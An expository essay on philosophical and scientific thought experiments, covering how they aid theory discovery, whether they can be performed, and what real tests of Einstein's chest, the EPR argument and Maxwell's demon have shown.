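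A thought experiment can also help someone come up with a theory. Other things can too, including a hearty breakfast, so Praëm and Steglich-Petersen propose a stricter test in *Philosophical Thought Experiments as Heuristics for Theory Discovery*. The thought experiment must help with some regularity, and it must be unsurprising that someone who considered it came up with that particular theory. Breakfast may meet the first condition, but it fails the second because it doesn't lead people towards any one theory.

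Their main example is the series of theories that followed Gettier's case. Smith had reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job, so the obvious repair was to define knowledge as justified true belief that does not rest on anything false. Keith Lehrer then imagined someone with equally good evidence that two people in his office, Mr Nogot and Mr Havit, each own a Ford. This person concludes that somebody in the office owns one. He is wrong about Nogot but right about Havit, and that seems to be enough for knowledge. So the next definition ruled out only false beliefs that were essential to the justification.

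Brian Skyrms replied with the case of a pyromaniac who expects a match to light because that brand always has. This match is defective and cannot be lit by friction, but a freak burst of radiation sets it alight. None of his evidence is false, yet he does not know that the match will light. Philosophers then tried requiring that no hidden fact would have destroyed the person's justification if he had learned of it.

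Praëm and Steglich-Petersen classify these cases by how they help improve theories. Gettier and Skyrms gave counterexamples to *sufficiency*, in which a person meets every condition in a definition of knowledge but lacks knowledge. The thinker identifies what prevents knowledge and adds a condition to exclude it. Lehrer gave a counterexample to *necessity*, in which a person has knowledge without meeting one of the conditions, so the thinker weakens or replaces that condition. *Open-ended* thought experiments can lead to new theories rather than only repairs to old ones. Some counterexamples give no such help. For example, if Mary's first sight of a red tomato refutes the view that the physical facts are all the facts, it does not suggest a small change that would save that view.

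One objection is that a philosopher may think of the new theory first and then design a case to suit it. Praëm and Steglich-Petersen accept that this sometimes happens and can be hard to detect afterwards. Their test makes it even harder to detect, because once we know the repair, we can easily feel that anyone would have thought of it. Still, it would be surprising if nobody had ever got an idea for a better definition from seeing exactly where the old one failed.

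Thought experiments can also lead to real ones. Mach considered them a necessary precondition for physical experiments, as Klassen notes in *The Science Thought Experiment* (2003). In 1818 the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson tried to discredit the wave theory of light by showing that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

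Running the experiment does not always add anything, however. Sorensen compares two cases. The first concerns the principle that nothing happens without a reason. If someone pulls equally on both ends of a perfectly uniform hair, there is no more reason for it to break in one place than in another, so the principle implies that it will never break, however hard the pull. This seems absurd, but if a barber found such a hair and it did hold, premise 4 would be in doubt. The second is Einstein's thought experiment about lightning striking a moving train, which shows that observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two events are simultaneous. Sorensen thinks carrying it out would add nothing to the demonstration.

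### Teaching, and the labels "qualitative" and "presentative"

Klassen defines a pedagogical thought experiment as the mental re-enactment of a natural process to clarify a concept or answer a student's question. It must also vary something, so that the feature of interest stands out. In one of his examples, two masses m₁ and m₂ hang from a string over a frictionless pulley, and students have to work out the acceleration without using Newton's laws. If m₂ is zero, m₁ falls freely with the acceleration of gravity, g. If m₁ is zero, m₂ falls freely, which counts as −g because the motion is in the opposite direction. If the masses are equal, neither accelerates. Klassen picks a simple formula that fits:

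a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

This is the correct formula, but squaring every mass in it gives another, g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²), that also fits all three imagined cases. For masses of two kilograms and one kilogram, the correct formula gives an acceleration of g/3, and the other gives 3g/5. The students need an assumption about simplicity, or a measurement, to choose between them.

A *qualitative* thought experiment shows the kind or direction of an effect but not its size. The pulley is qualitative if students use it only to work out which way the masses will move, which people are good at imagining. Leibniz's falling bodies are quantitative because he could calculate that the light one lands exactly twice as fast.

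A *presentative* thought experiment is meant to make an already accepted result plain, not to establish it. Newton's cannonball is presentative for anyone who already accepts his theory of gravity. Neither "qualitative" nor "presentative" is a standard category, and no standard scheme combines them with whether anyone can perform the experiment or test its conclusion. The nearest common term to "presentative" is "illustrative", which *Thought Experiments in Current Metaphilosophical Debates* uses for a hypothetical example that shows particularly well what a theory or definition amounts to. "Illustrative" is slightly broader, because someone can illustrate a theory that nobody accepts.

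### Galili's two axes

Igal Galili, a physics education researcher, classifies the uses of thought experiments along two axes. One runs from relying on theory to relying on intuition, experience or how things appear. The other runs from trying to falsify a claim to trying to confirm one.

| | To confirm | To falsify |
|---|---|---|
| **Relying on theory** | A twin who makes a fast return trip through space comes back younger than the twin who stayed at home, as special relativity implies. | Someone who caught up with a beam of light would see a wave standing still, which is a problem for optics before relativity. |
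| **Relying on appearance** | Stevin's loop of chain obviously will not start sliding by itself, which supports his law for weights on slopes. | A lance with a point at both ends would fly as well as any other, although air behind it would have almost nothing to push on. |

The lance example comes from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, who used it to argue against the Aristotelian idea that air closing in behind a projectile keeps it moving.

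A thought experiment can change its place in this table as its use changes over time. Stevin could rely on nobody expecting a chain to slide forever, but a physicist today can cite theory, namely the conservation of energy. Poisson meant his bright spot to falsify the wave theory of light, but lecturers now use it to confirm that theory. Galili therefore labels the uses of thought experiments, not the thought experiments themselves.

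### Several labels for one thought experiment

Einstein recalled that at sixteen he imagined chasing a beam of light at the speed of light. He would see an electromagnetic wave that varied from place to place but did not move. Neither experience nor Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, seemed to allow this.

Einstein's thought experiment about travelling beside a light beam is a possibility refuter. Newton's mechanics (S) allows an observer to move at the speed of light (I). If such an observer travelled beside a beam (C), there would be a stationary light wave (W), which Maxwell's equations rule out. "Possible" here means allowed by the laws of physics, a kind of restriction Sorensen accepts. A nineteenth-century physicist could have rejected premise 4, that W is impossible, by holding that Maxwell's equations, in their usual form, apply only to observers at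 rest in the aether. To block this reply, Einstein needed a further principle, that the laws of physics are the same for the moving observer as for one at rest on the Earth.

The thought experiment is also destructive, and it is qualitative because its result is a kind of wave, not a number. Einstein used it as an aid to discovery and later wrote that it contained the germ of special relativity. It did not make that theory unsurprising, so it would do poorly on the test that Praëm and Steglich-Petersen propose for philosophy. It is presentative when used in a lecture to students who already accept relativity. Klassen doubts that it teaches them much, since few students understand Maxwell's equations well enough to reach the conclusion themselves.

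None of these labels shows whether anyone could perform the experiment or test its conclusion. Nobody could perform it, because accelerating an observer with mass to the speed of light would take infinite energy. But physicists can test the conclusion that no observer can catch up with light. However much energy they give electrons in a particle accelerator, the electrons get closer to the speed of light without reaching it.

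## What does it mean to say that a thought experiment cannot be performed?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists physical, technological, ethical and financial reasons why the real counterpart of a thought experiment can be impossible. "Impossible" is a strong word for some of these, because a shortage of money may be temporary, while a conflict with the laws of nature is permanent unless physicists are wrong about the laws. Nobody can travel beside a beam of light, for example, because that would take infinite energy. Schrödinger's cat experiment has not been performed either, but it would require only some cheap equipment and an experimenter willing to risk killing the cat.

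### Six obstacles

Some thought experiments could be performed but haven't been. In a version of Gettier's case, Smith reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier, and so correctly believes that it is 8:28. Anyone with a broken clock could arrange this, but philosophers don't, because watching Smith would not reveal whether he *knows* the time.

Other experiments, such as Schrödinger's cat, would cost too much or be wrong to perform. Putting a real cat in the chamber would also settle very little, since whoever opened it would find the cat alive or dead, as both quantum theory and common sense predict.

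An experiment can also be beyond present technology. According to special relativity, a twin who travels at 87 per cent of the speed of light ages one year for every two that pass at home. Accelerating a 100-tonne spaceship to that speed would take about 9 × 10²¹ joules, roughly eighty years of the world's current electricity output. Nobody can supply that much energy to a ship, but the amount is finite and supplying it would not violate any law of nature.

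Frictionless planes are a different case, because experimenters can approach one without ever reaching it. A block sliding at speed v on a level surface stops after a distance v²/2μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction as a fraction of the block's weight. At two metres per second, the block slides about 2 metres if μ is 0.1, 20 metres if μ is 0.01 and 200 metres if μ is 0.001. The claim that it would slide forever without friction describes the limit of this series. *What notion of possibility should We use in assessing scientific thought experiments?* (El Skaf, 2017) reports that the philosopher Ronald Laymon treats thought experiments in general as ideal limits of real ones, and asks their defenders to show that a series of refinements leads towards the imagined case.

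Laymon's demand is a good one, because the results in some series do not approach the idealized result, and reasoning from the ideal case to a real one can then give the wrong answer. In the eighteenth century, Jean d'Alembert calculated that a ball moving steadily through a fluid with no viscosity would meet no resistance. Yet in real fluids of lower and lower viscosity, a fast ball still meets considerable resistance, because it leaves a turbulent wake.

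Travelling beside a light beam is contrary to the laws of nature, and is not a limit that real experiments can approach. A spaceship can get closer and closer to the speed of light, but its crew will always measure the light moving away from them at the same speed, so they never get any nearer to seeing a wave stand still. *Weak realism, counterfactuals, and decay of geometry at small scales* (Tresser, 2018) reserves the word "counterfactual" for experiments of this kind, such as going back in time to redo a measurement. Most philosophers use the word far more widely.

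Finally, a scenario can contradict itself. Imagine a village barber who shaves all the men in the village who do not shave themselves, and no others. If he shaves himself, he breaks the rule against shaving men who shave themselves, and if he doesn't, he breaks the rule that he shaves every man who does not. Such a barber would be impossible whatever the laws of nature were. The philosopher Rachel Cooper argues that working through a thought experiment ends either in a consistent model or in a contradiction. The barber shows why this work is necessary, since his description seems consistent until we ask who shaves him.

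In his 1992 book, Sorensen sorts thought experiments by their "grounds for inaction" into unimprovables, unaffordables and impossibles. Doing an unimprovable experiment would add nothing, as Sorensen believes of Einstein's lightning and train. An unaffordable one is not worth what it would take to do, and an impossible one cannot be done. Unimprovables do not belong among the six obstacles, because there may be nothing to prevent anyone from doing them. Sorensen asks why people leave an experiment undone, and an experiment can be both unimprovable and impossible.

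### Duhem's fictitious experiments

The French physicist Pierre Duhem was much less accepting of unperformed experiments. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), he warned against what he called fictitious experiments and, as Buzzoni explains, listed four kinds.

The first is the experiment that nobody has performed. A physicist tries to justify a principle by describing an experiment that would support it if it succeeded. But he expects success only because he already believes the principle, so the argument is circular. Duhem complained that this offers "an experiment to be done for an experiment done".

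The second is the experiment that nobody could perform precisely enough. Duhem's example was an experiment that André-Marie Ampère imagined but did not carry out, to prove that the force between electric currents weakens with the square of the distance. Rough results would fit this law and several others. Doubling the distance leaves 25 per cent of the force if it weakens with the square of the distance, and about 22 per cent if the power is 2.2 instead of 2. A measurement that could be wrong by a fifth would not distinguish between the two laws.

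Duhem called the third kind absolutely unperformable because it relies on bodies nobody has found in nature and properties nobody has observed. His example came from Gustave Robin, who based his account of chemical reactions on "witness bodies" that could start or stop a reaction just by being present.

The fourth is the absurd experiment, which treats something as an observed fact although observing it would involve a contradiction. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had taken it as an experimental fact that a charged piece of metal has no electricity in its interior. Duhem replied that testing a point inside a piece of copper requires removing the copper there, and then the point is no longer inside the copper. Buzzoni answers that experimenters could hollow out smaller and smaller cavities and check whether the walls are always uncharged. This seems right, because the experimenters would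 have ordinary inductive evidence about solid copper even without testing it directly, and Duhem's objection would rule out a great deal of good physics.

Buzzoni argues that in these pages Duhem only refused to let thought experiments pass for experiments that someone had performed. The usual reading, which Buzzoni finds in Brown, Nersessian and others, is that Duhem rejected thought experiments altogether. One piece of evidence for Buzzoni's reading is a footnote Mach added to his own essay in 1906, where he wrote that Duhem "rightly warns" against presenting thought experiments as physical ones. Mach would hardly have praised an attack on his whole method. Duhem's choice of words also supports Buzzoni. He had reviewed the French translation of Mach's *Mechanics*, which used *expérimentation mentale* for "thought experiment", yet he wrote *expérience fictive*, perhaps because he had something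 narrower in mind.

Ulrich Kühne, a historian of the subject, suggests instead that Mach accepted the criticism and quietly gave up his view to avoid a quarrel with an ally. Buzzoni finds no sign of this in Mach's later writings and points out that Mach was usually open about changing his mind.

Buzzoni's reading fits the first two kinds very well, since there Duhem objects to passing off a prediction as a result. It fits the third less well. A physicist who admitted that witness bodies were imaginary would be deceiving nobody, but it is hard to believe that this would have satisfied Duhem. Mach's footnote is also only indirect evidence of what Duhem meant, because it shows how Mach understood him. Probably Duhem had no objection to imagining an experiment in order to plan one, but did not think that imagining it could justify anything.

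### Schlick's criterion

Moritz Schlick, who founded the Vienna Circle of philosophers in the 1920s, also wanted to tie thought experiments to experience, but his requirement was weaker. He held that a question is a good one if we can imagine the experiences that would answer it. In the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, Daniel Dohrn uses this view and Schlick's own examples to reconstruct a criterion for thought experiments. By this criterion, a thought experiment is meaningful only if we can imagine experiences that would confirm that its scenario is real, whether or not anyone could produce those experiences.

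Schlick adapted one example from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, in which everything in the universe becomes a hundred times longer, wider and taller overnight. Schlick would wake up 180 metres tall and write with a 15-metre fountain pen, but his ruler would have grown too, so he would measure himself and find no change. (Masses and forces would have to change to match. If flesh and rock kept their density, his weight would have grown far more than the strength of his bones, and he would notice when he tried to stand.) Since no experience could reveal the enlargement, Schlick concluded that the enlarged universe is no different from the original.

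The enlargement scenario fails Schlick's criterion, but Dohrn argues that it is still useful because it poses a problem for Schlick's opponent. Someone who believes that bodies have an absolute size, apart from any comparison with other bodies, has to treat the enlargement as a real possibility and then say what it would consist in.

Schlick thought that surviving one's own death passes the test, because he could easily imagine watching his own funeral without a body. Bernard Williams objected that Schlick had not explained what would make the spectator Schlick. Either way, the example shows that the criterion has little to do with performability. Watching without eyes presumably violates the laws of nature but passes the test, while the overnight enlargement fails for a reason unrelated to technique or cost.

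The criterion is too strict as a general rule. Dohrn points out that we can make sense of a universe in which intelligent life never appears, although nobody could be there to confirm it. The criterion also explains little about the cases that meet it. Anyone can imagine discovering that Smith's clock has stopped, but this does not help us decide whether Smith knows the time.

### What Einstein's box needed

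Many philosophers have wanted a firmer restriction than Schlick's. They hold that the scenario of any successful scientific thought experiment must be possible under the laws of nature, apart from some necessary idealizations. El Skaf calls this the nomological possibility thesis and finds versions of it in several writers who otherwise disagree. Kuhn held that nothing in the imagined situation may be "entirely unfamiliar or strange", and Buzzoni holds that every thought experiment must be translatable into a real one. El Skaf argues that the thesis is right about some thought experiments and wrong about others, using Einstein's box of light and Maxwell's demon as his main examples.

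Einstein wanted to use the box of light to show that someone could, in principle, measure both a photon's energy and the time of its escape as precisely as they liked. That is a claim about what can be done, so his argument fails if the laws of nature do not allow such a measurement.

Einstein had said almost nothing about how to weigh the box, so Bohr supplied the details, down to a pointer and a scale, and worked out what the weighing would do to the clock. When he combined the time needed for the weighing with the effect of gravity on the clock, the strength of gravity and the uncertainty in the box's height both cancelled out. The obstacle is therefore a law of physics, which better technique could not overcome. To measure the energy of a single green photon to within one per cent, someone who can read the box's height to a millimetre needs at least 18 days for the weighing. Reading the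 height to a thousandth of a millimetre would disturb the clock less per second, but the weighing would take almost fifty years. In both cases the clock ends up uncertain by about a sixth of a trillionth of a second. Moving the experiment to the Moon, where gravity is six times weaker, would not change this, because the effect on the clock would be six times smaller per second but the weighing would take six times longer.

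Einstein's experiment is therefore unperformable only in a limited sense. Even if Bohr is right, someone could build the box, release a photon and weigh what is left, but they could not get both results as precisely as Einstein needed. El Skaf adds that Bohr refuted this particular design, which leaves open whether every conceivable design would fail. But after Bohr's reply, it was up to critics of the uncertainty relation to describe a design that works.

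### What Maxwell's demon did not need

James Clerk Maxwell described his demon in an 1867 letter, hoping to "pick a hole" in the second law of thermodynamics, and published it in his *Theory of Heat* in 1871. As he stated the law, a sealed and insulated vessel of gas, at the same temperature and pressure throughout, cannot develop a difference in either unless someone does work on it. The gas molecules move at many different speeds, but their average speed is the same everywhere. Maxwell divided the vessel into two parts, A and B, with a small hole between them. He imagined a being who can see individual molecules and who opens and closes the hole so that only fast molecules pass from A to B and only slow ones from B to A. B gets hotter and A gets colder, although nobody has done any work.

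Maxwell did not explain how the being sees the molecules or what powers it. He was arguing against the view, held by Rudolf Clausius and at first by Ludwig Boltzmann, that the second law applies without exception at every scale and follows from the mechanics of molecules. Mechanics allows the fast molecules to end up in B and the slow ones in A, whether or not anything could steer them there, so the law cannot follow from the mechanics of single molecules alone. Maxwell concluded that the law is statistical rather than false. By statistical he meant that it holds for people who can only deal with molecules in large masses.

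A simpler case shows that the outcome can occur without a demon. If ten molecules wander at random around a box, the chance of finding all ten in the left half at any given moment is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. For a hundred molecules the chance is about one in 10³⁰, and a real vessel contains vastly more molecules. The demon makes it easy to picture an outcome that mechanics permits but nobody would ever see.

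According to El Skaf, Josef Loschmidt in 1876 described a way of separating molecules without a demon, believed that it was physically possible, and concluded that mankind would have an inexhaustible supply of work from heat. That conclusion fails if the method is physically impossible. Maxwell claimed less, and his conclusion does not depend on whether the demon is physically possible.

Later physicists asked whether anything could do the demon's job. In 1912 Marian von Smoluchowski considered a trapdoor with a weak spring, which molecules can push open from one side only. Molecules would not collect on the other side, because a door light enough for them to push is also light enough for heat to shake, so it keeps opening by itself and letting them back. Richard Feynman later gave a similar analysis of a toothed wheel with a catch, or pawl, that lets it turn only forwards. Molecules striking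 vanes on the wheel's axle are meant to drive it round. Lifting the pawl over a tooth takes energy ε, and the chance that random jolts supply it is proportional to e^(−ε/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If everything is at the same temperature, the pawl is as likely to jump up by itself and let the wheel slip back as the vanes are to push the wheel forward, so on average the wheel doesn't advance.

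Smoluchowski and Feynman asked whether the second law still holds, and their answers do not affect Maxwell's point. El Skaf considers it an open question whether *every* possible demon would fail, and notes that philosophers of physics have recently argued for both answers. Later work also includes laboratory versions of the demon.

Ian Hacking denied that the demon belongs to a thought experiment. He called it part of a fantasy, because nobody could conduct the experiment, however much they idealized it. El Skaf replies that this assumes the restriction in dispute, and that philosophers routinely treat the demon as a standard example. The second point is not strong, since philosophers could be using "thought experiment" loosely. A better answer is that the demon does what thought experiments are supposed to do. Someone imagines a situation, follows it to a result and draws a good conclusion.

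El Skaf's argument relies on the result of the sorting being possible, with fast molecules on one side and slow ones on the other, but it does not require the process of sorting to be physically possible. If mechanics had ruled out that result, the demon would have shown nothing about the second law.

### A rule for destructive and constructive cases

These examples suggest that a destructive thought experiment needs only a scenario that its target theory allows, while a constructive one needs a scenario governed by the real laws of nature.

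The first half explains why Einstein's chase after a light beam worked. Real observers cannot reach the speed of light, but Newton's mechanics allows it, so a defender of Newton could not object that the chase was impossible. It also explains why Poincaré's overnight enlargement can trouble someone who believes in absolute size, even if Schlick is right that the enlargement makes no sense.

The box of light is a harder case for the rule, because the uncertainty relation comes from quantum theory, which in 1930 included nothing about the effect of gravity on clocks. If a scenario only had to satisfy the target theory, Einstein's would pass and Bohr's reply would be irrelevant, which is close to Popper's complaint. But Einstein was trying to show that the relation fails in nature, and he used relativity to calculate the energy from the lost mass. A critic can work entirely within a theory to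 argue that it contradicts itself, but to argue that it is false of the world, he has to respect the real laws, including any that he brings in himself.

Whether an unperformable thought experiment counts against a philosophical theory can also depend on the theory's scope. Derek Parfit imagined a person dividing in two, with each half of the brain going into a different body, and asked which of the resulting people, if either, would be the original. Kathleen Wilkes rejected such cases because the laws that make us human beings rule out splitting. Her objection is reasonable if the theory is only about human beings as they are. But if the theory is meant to say what would make *any* conceivable person the same person over time, its defender has to explain what happens in Parfit's case too.

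The second half of the rule is too strict. John Norton describes a machine, large enough to hold a banquet, that runs whatever is inside it backwards in time. Diners bring up their food, chew it back into fresh morsels and return it to their plates with their forks. El Skaf classes the machine as contrary to the laws of nature, but it still supports the true claim that the basic laws work equally well in both directions of time, although the events we see do not. The reversed dinner is compatible with those laws, and the machine only shows it to us. So the real laws have to govern whatever the conclusion rests on, but the rest of the scenario can break them.

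Even with this correction, the rule for constructive cases is hard to apply. Newton's thought experiment about two spheres in an otherwise empty universe was meant to support absolute space, and it had to use the laws that would really hold in such a universe. Mach objected that nobody knew those laws. A thinker who already knew all the relevant laws could work out the answer from them, so constructive thought experiments are most useful where it is hardest to check that they obey the rule.

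### Tractability

A scenario can be possible and still be the wrong one for the question. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, a paper for researchers who study how people use computers, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) distinguish *realizability* from *tractability*. They call a thought experiment realizable if somebody could replicate it in a world without physical, ethical, time or financial limits. They think a useful thought experiment need not be realizable, but it must be tractable, which means that its scenario must properly test the claim in question without making the answer trivial.

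Their main example is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send out correct answers without understanding them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Ajmani and colleagues change the task in their "Pi Room", where people pass in a number n and the person inside looks up the nth digit of pi in a book that contains all of them. Such a book is physically impossible because the digits never end, but the thought experiment would fail even if the book existed, because looking up a digit requires no understanding from anyone. The Pi Room therefore cannot show whether a computer lacks something that a person has.

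If the questions stop at the millionth digit, anyone can set up the room with a desk and a thick book, but it is just as useless as before.

The definition of realizability is odd, though, because in a world with no physical limits, people could travel beside light beams, and almost the only unrealizable experiments would be self-contradictory ones. Ajmani and colleagues seem to have the ordinary meaning in mind when they add that unlimited money and fictitious characters are no reason to reject a thought experiment. Their distinction is useful if "realizable" has that meaning.

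It also helps identify what the dispute about Searle's room is about. Some critics object that a person shut in a windowless room is a poor model of a computer that can sense and act on its surroundings, as a robot does. This is an objection to the room's tractability. Searle replied by adding such contact with the world to the scenario and arguing that the person inside would still not understand Chinese. Building either version would not settle the dispute, because both sides already agree about which symbols would come out.

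## What has been learned when thought experiments were tested or carried out?

A thought experiment is *testable* if some observation could support or refute its conclusion, whether or not anyone can build the scenario. In physics, an observation can sometimes settle the conclusion of a thought experiment that nobody has carried out. Nobody has built Einstein's chest in empty space, for example, but astronomers have often tested what he inferred from it. The case of Smith and the stopped clock is realizable, meaning that someone could set it up, but it is not testable, and building Searle's room would also settle nothing.

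### Einstein's chest and the bending of light

Einstein imagined a large chest, usually an elevator in later versions, far from any star or planet. A steady pull on a rope attached to the lid makes the chest accelerate. When an observer inside lets go of a ball, the floor comes up to meet it, and to her the ball seems to fall. Balls of any weight seem to fall equally fast, as they do under gravity in a vacuum. Einstein concluded that everything in the chest happens just as it would in a chest at rest in a uniform gravitational field. Physicists call this the equivalence principle.

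Suppose a ray of light enters the chest through one wall and crosses to the other. If the chest is three metres wide, the crossing takes a hundred-millionth of a second. If the chest accelerates upwards at the rate of a falling body on Earth, the floor gains about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres on the light during the crossing, so the observer sees the ray curve downwards by that amount. By the equivalence principle, gravity must bend light too. The chest would be a poor test of this, because the bend is less than a third of the width of a proton. Starlight passing the Sun is a much better test, because the Sun's gravity is stronger and the light takes far longer to pass it.

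Norton (2016), in *The Worst Thought Experiment*, points out that Einstein takes a large step here. The observer knows only that *bodies* fall as they would under gravity, but Einstein extends this to every process, including the ticking of clocks and the path of light. Norton thinks readers would hesitate to accept this without the story, but accept it in a thought experiment because they trust the narrator to have picked a typical case.

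In 1911 Einstein added up the small bends along the path of a ray that just grazes the Sun. The total is 2GM/c²R, where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light, and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. With modern values, this is about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1915 he repeated the calculation with his finished general theory of relativity and got twice as much, about 1.75 arcseconds. The missing half comes from the curvature of space around the Sun. Space inside one small chest is almost exactly flat, so the observer cannot detect the curvature. It affects only how neighbouring chests fit together along the ray, and in 1911 Einstein had assumed that they fit together as they would in flat space.

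The German astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea to test the smaller figure during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians detained him. Good photographs would have contradicted Einstein's prediction.

British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. At Sobral in Brazil, a small telescope gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds, with a probable error of 0.12. On the island of Príncipe, Arthur Eddington's photographs gave 1.61, with a probable error of 0.30. A larger telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to half of Einstein's prediction, but the astronomers gave it little weight because its images were out of focus. Critics later suspected them of favouring Einstein. In 1979 staff at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the blurred plates with a modern machine and got about 1.55, which supports the original decision.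 Radio astronomers have since measured the deflection far more precisely. Almost two million observations of 541 radio sources, reported in 2004, agreed with general relativity to within about two parts in ten thousand.

So the thought experiment got the effect right but its size wrong by a factor of two. The same reasoning gives an accurate figure for clocks. A clock near the floor should run slower than a clock at height h above it by a fraction gh/c², the effect Bohr used against Einstein's box of light. In 1960 Robert Pound and Glen Rebka tested this with gamma rays in a 22.5-metre tower at Harvard, where the predicted difference is 2.5 parts in 10¹⁵, and confirmed it to within ten per cent. The chest gave the wrong size only for light because the bending of a ray passing the Sun depends on the curvature of space, while the difference between clocks at two heights in a uniform field does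 not.

A correct conclusion also does not prove that the reasoning behind it was good. In 1801 Johann von Soldner treated light as a stream of Newtonian particles and, without using the equivalence principle, calculated nearly the same deflection as Einstein's early result, which was half the actual amount. If astronomers had only been able to tell that starlight bends, they could not have distinguished Soldner's reasons from Einstein's.

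### From Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen to Bell

In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen tried to show that quantum theory leaves something out. They imagined two particles that interact and then fly far apart, in a state where the distance between them and their total momentum both have exact values. Quantum theory allows such a state. Someone who measures the position of particle 1 can work out the position of particle 2, and someone who measures the momentum of particle 1 instead can work out the momentum of particle 2. Their argument went as follows:

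1. If we can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing a particle, the particle really has that value.
2. Measuring particle 1 does not disturb particle 2, which is far away. (This assumption is now called *locality*.)
3. So particle 2 has both an exact position and an exact momentum.
4. No quantum state includes exact values for both, so quantum theory is incomplete.

Bohr accepted the predictions but not the argument. He held that the choice of what to measure on particle 1 helps determine what anyone can meaningfully say about particle 2. Since he and Einstein agreed about what every instrument would show, performing the experiment could not have settled their dispute.

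In 1964 the physicist John Bell found measurements for which the two sides should expect different results. He used a variant by David Bohm in which each measurement has only two possible outcomes. Most laboratories use a version that John Clauser and three colleagues published in 1969, which works well with pairs of photons. Each photon meets a polarizer, which sends it one way (+1) or the other (−1). The experimenters on the left and right each choose between two angles for their own polarizer.

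Suppose that each pair leaves the source with its results already fixed. The left photon would give A at one angle and A′ at the other, and the right photon would give B or B′. Now consider

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. The argument requires locality because A must not depend on which angle the experimenter on the right chooses.

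Quantum theory predicts a different result. For suitably prepared photons, the average product of the two results is cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the polarizers. With settings of 0° and 45° on the left and 22.5° and −22.5° on the right, the first three averages are each 0.707 and the last is −0.707. Subtracting the last from the sum of the others gives about 2.83, the maximum quantum theory allows.

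In 1982 Alain Aspect and his colleagues in France measured 2.697 ± 0.015 with photons from calcium atoms. Quantum theory predicted 2.70 for their slightly imperfect equipment. In another experiment that year, the results still exceeded Bell's limit when they redirected the photons between differently set polarizers about every ten nanoseconds. Light needed forty nanoseconds to cross the twelve metres between the two sides, so a signal about one side's setting had little chance to affect the result on the other.

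Two gaps remained. The switching was regular, so the photons' behaviour could in principle have depended on the upcoming settings, and the detectors missed most of the photons, so the pairs they caught might have been unrepresentative. In 2015 three teams closed both gaps at once. A group in Delft used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart, counted all 245 trials, and obtained 2.42 ± 0.20. With so few trials, a local theory would still have had about a 4 per cent chance of matching that result. Teams in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, used photons and many more trials, and reduced that chance to less than one in a million.

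The tests count against premise 2 of the 1935 argument. A defender of locality now has to give up another of Bell's assumptions, such as that the experimenters' choices are independent of whatever the particles carry. The tests do not show that quantum theory is complete. In Bohm's 1952 theory, particles have exact positions at all times, and the theory matches quantum theory's predictions only because it also lets distant particles influence one another.

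None of these tests was the experiment that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen imagined. In 2004 a group at the University of Rochester came much closer by measuring the positions and momenta of paired photons. They found the strong correlations they expected. But a model in which each photon carries a position and a momentum can reproduce such correlations, so the result was less informative than those of the other tests. Bell had to add the intermediate angles and new mathematics to get a test that could count against Einstein's view. Atkinson (2001), in *Experiments and Thought Experiments in Natural Science*, admires the 1935 thought experiment for leading to this work, not for being correct.

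### Demons in the laboratory

Maxwell used his demon to argue that the second law of thermodynamics is statistical, and physicists could test that conclusion without a demon. Pollen-sized particles in water jiggle constantly, and in 1905 Einstein attributed this to collisions with water molecules. Norton explains that whenever the collisions lift a particle, heat has turned entirely into work. If the second law had no exceptions, this could not happen.

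Most laboratory demons follow a design that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1929. A single molecule moves around in a box at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half the molecule is in, and attaches a weight so that the molecule lifts it by pushing the partition towards the empty half. The pressure of a one-molecule gas in a volume V is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. As the gas expands from half the box to the whole of it, the work it does is

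∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2 ≈ 0.69 kT.

Heat from the surroundings replaces the energy the molecule lost doing work, and the demon can start again. The demon seems to have obtained kT ln 2 of work by using one bit of information, whether the molecule was on the left or the right.

In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) built a device that works on this principle but looks nothing like Szilard's box. They joined plastic beads 287 nanometres wide into one particle and fixed it to a glass surface at a single point, where collisions with water molecules turned it at random. Electric fields acted on it like a spiral staircase, so that turning one way meant climbing. Left alone, the particle drifted down. A camera checked it every 44 milliseconds, and if it had turned far enough upwards, a computer shifted the field to block its way back. The particle climbed when the computer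 reacted within 1.1 milliseconds, but when the computer was slow, the particle had already slipped back before the field shifted, and it drifted down.

The particle gained on average 0.062 kT per cycle more than the work that the shifting field did on it. It was in the right place in only about 6 per cent of the checks, so a check supplied much less than one bit of information on average, which could yield at most 0.22 kT. The efficiency was therefore 28 per cent.

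Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, came closer to Szilard's figure of kT ln 2. They cooled two tiny metal islands to a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. One extra electron could hop between the islands and was equally likely to be on either. A detector located the electron, and a quick change of voltage trapped it there. The voltage was then slowly changed back, and the electron absorbed heat as it began to hop again. Over 2,944 cycles, they extracted an average of 75 per cent of kT ln 2 per cycle. Without the measurement, they would have set the voltage for the wrong island half the time, and the device would have used up work instead of supplying it.

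Koski and colleagues list two physical differences from Szilard's engine. Each island contains a huge number of other electrons, and a voltage replaces the partition. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) also notes the absence of a partition.

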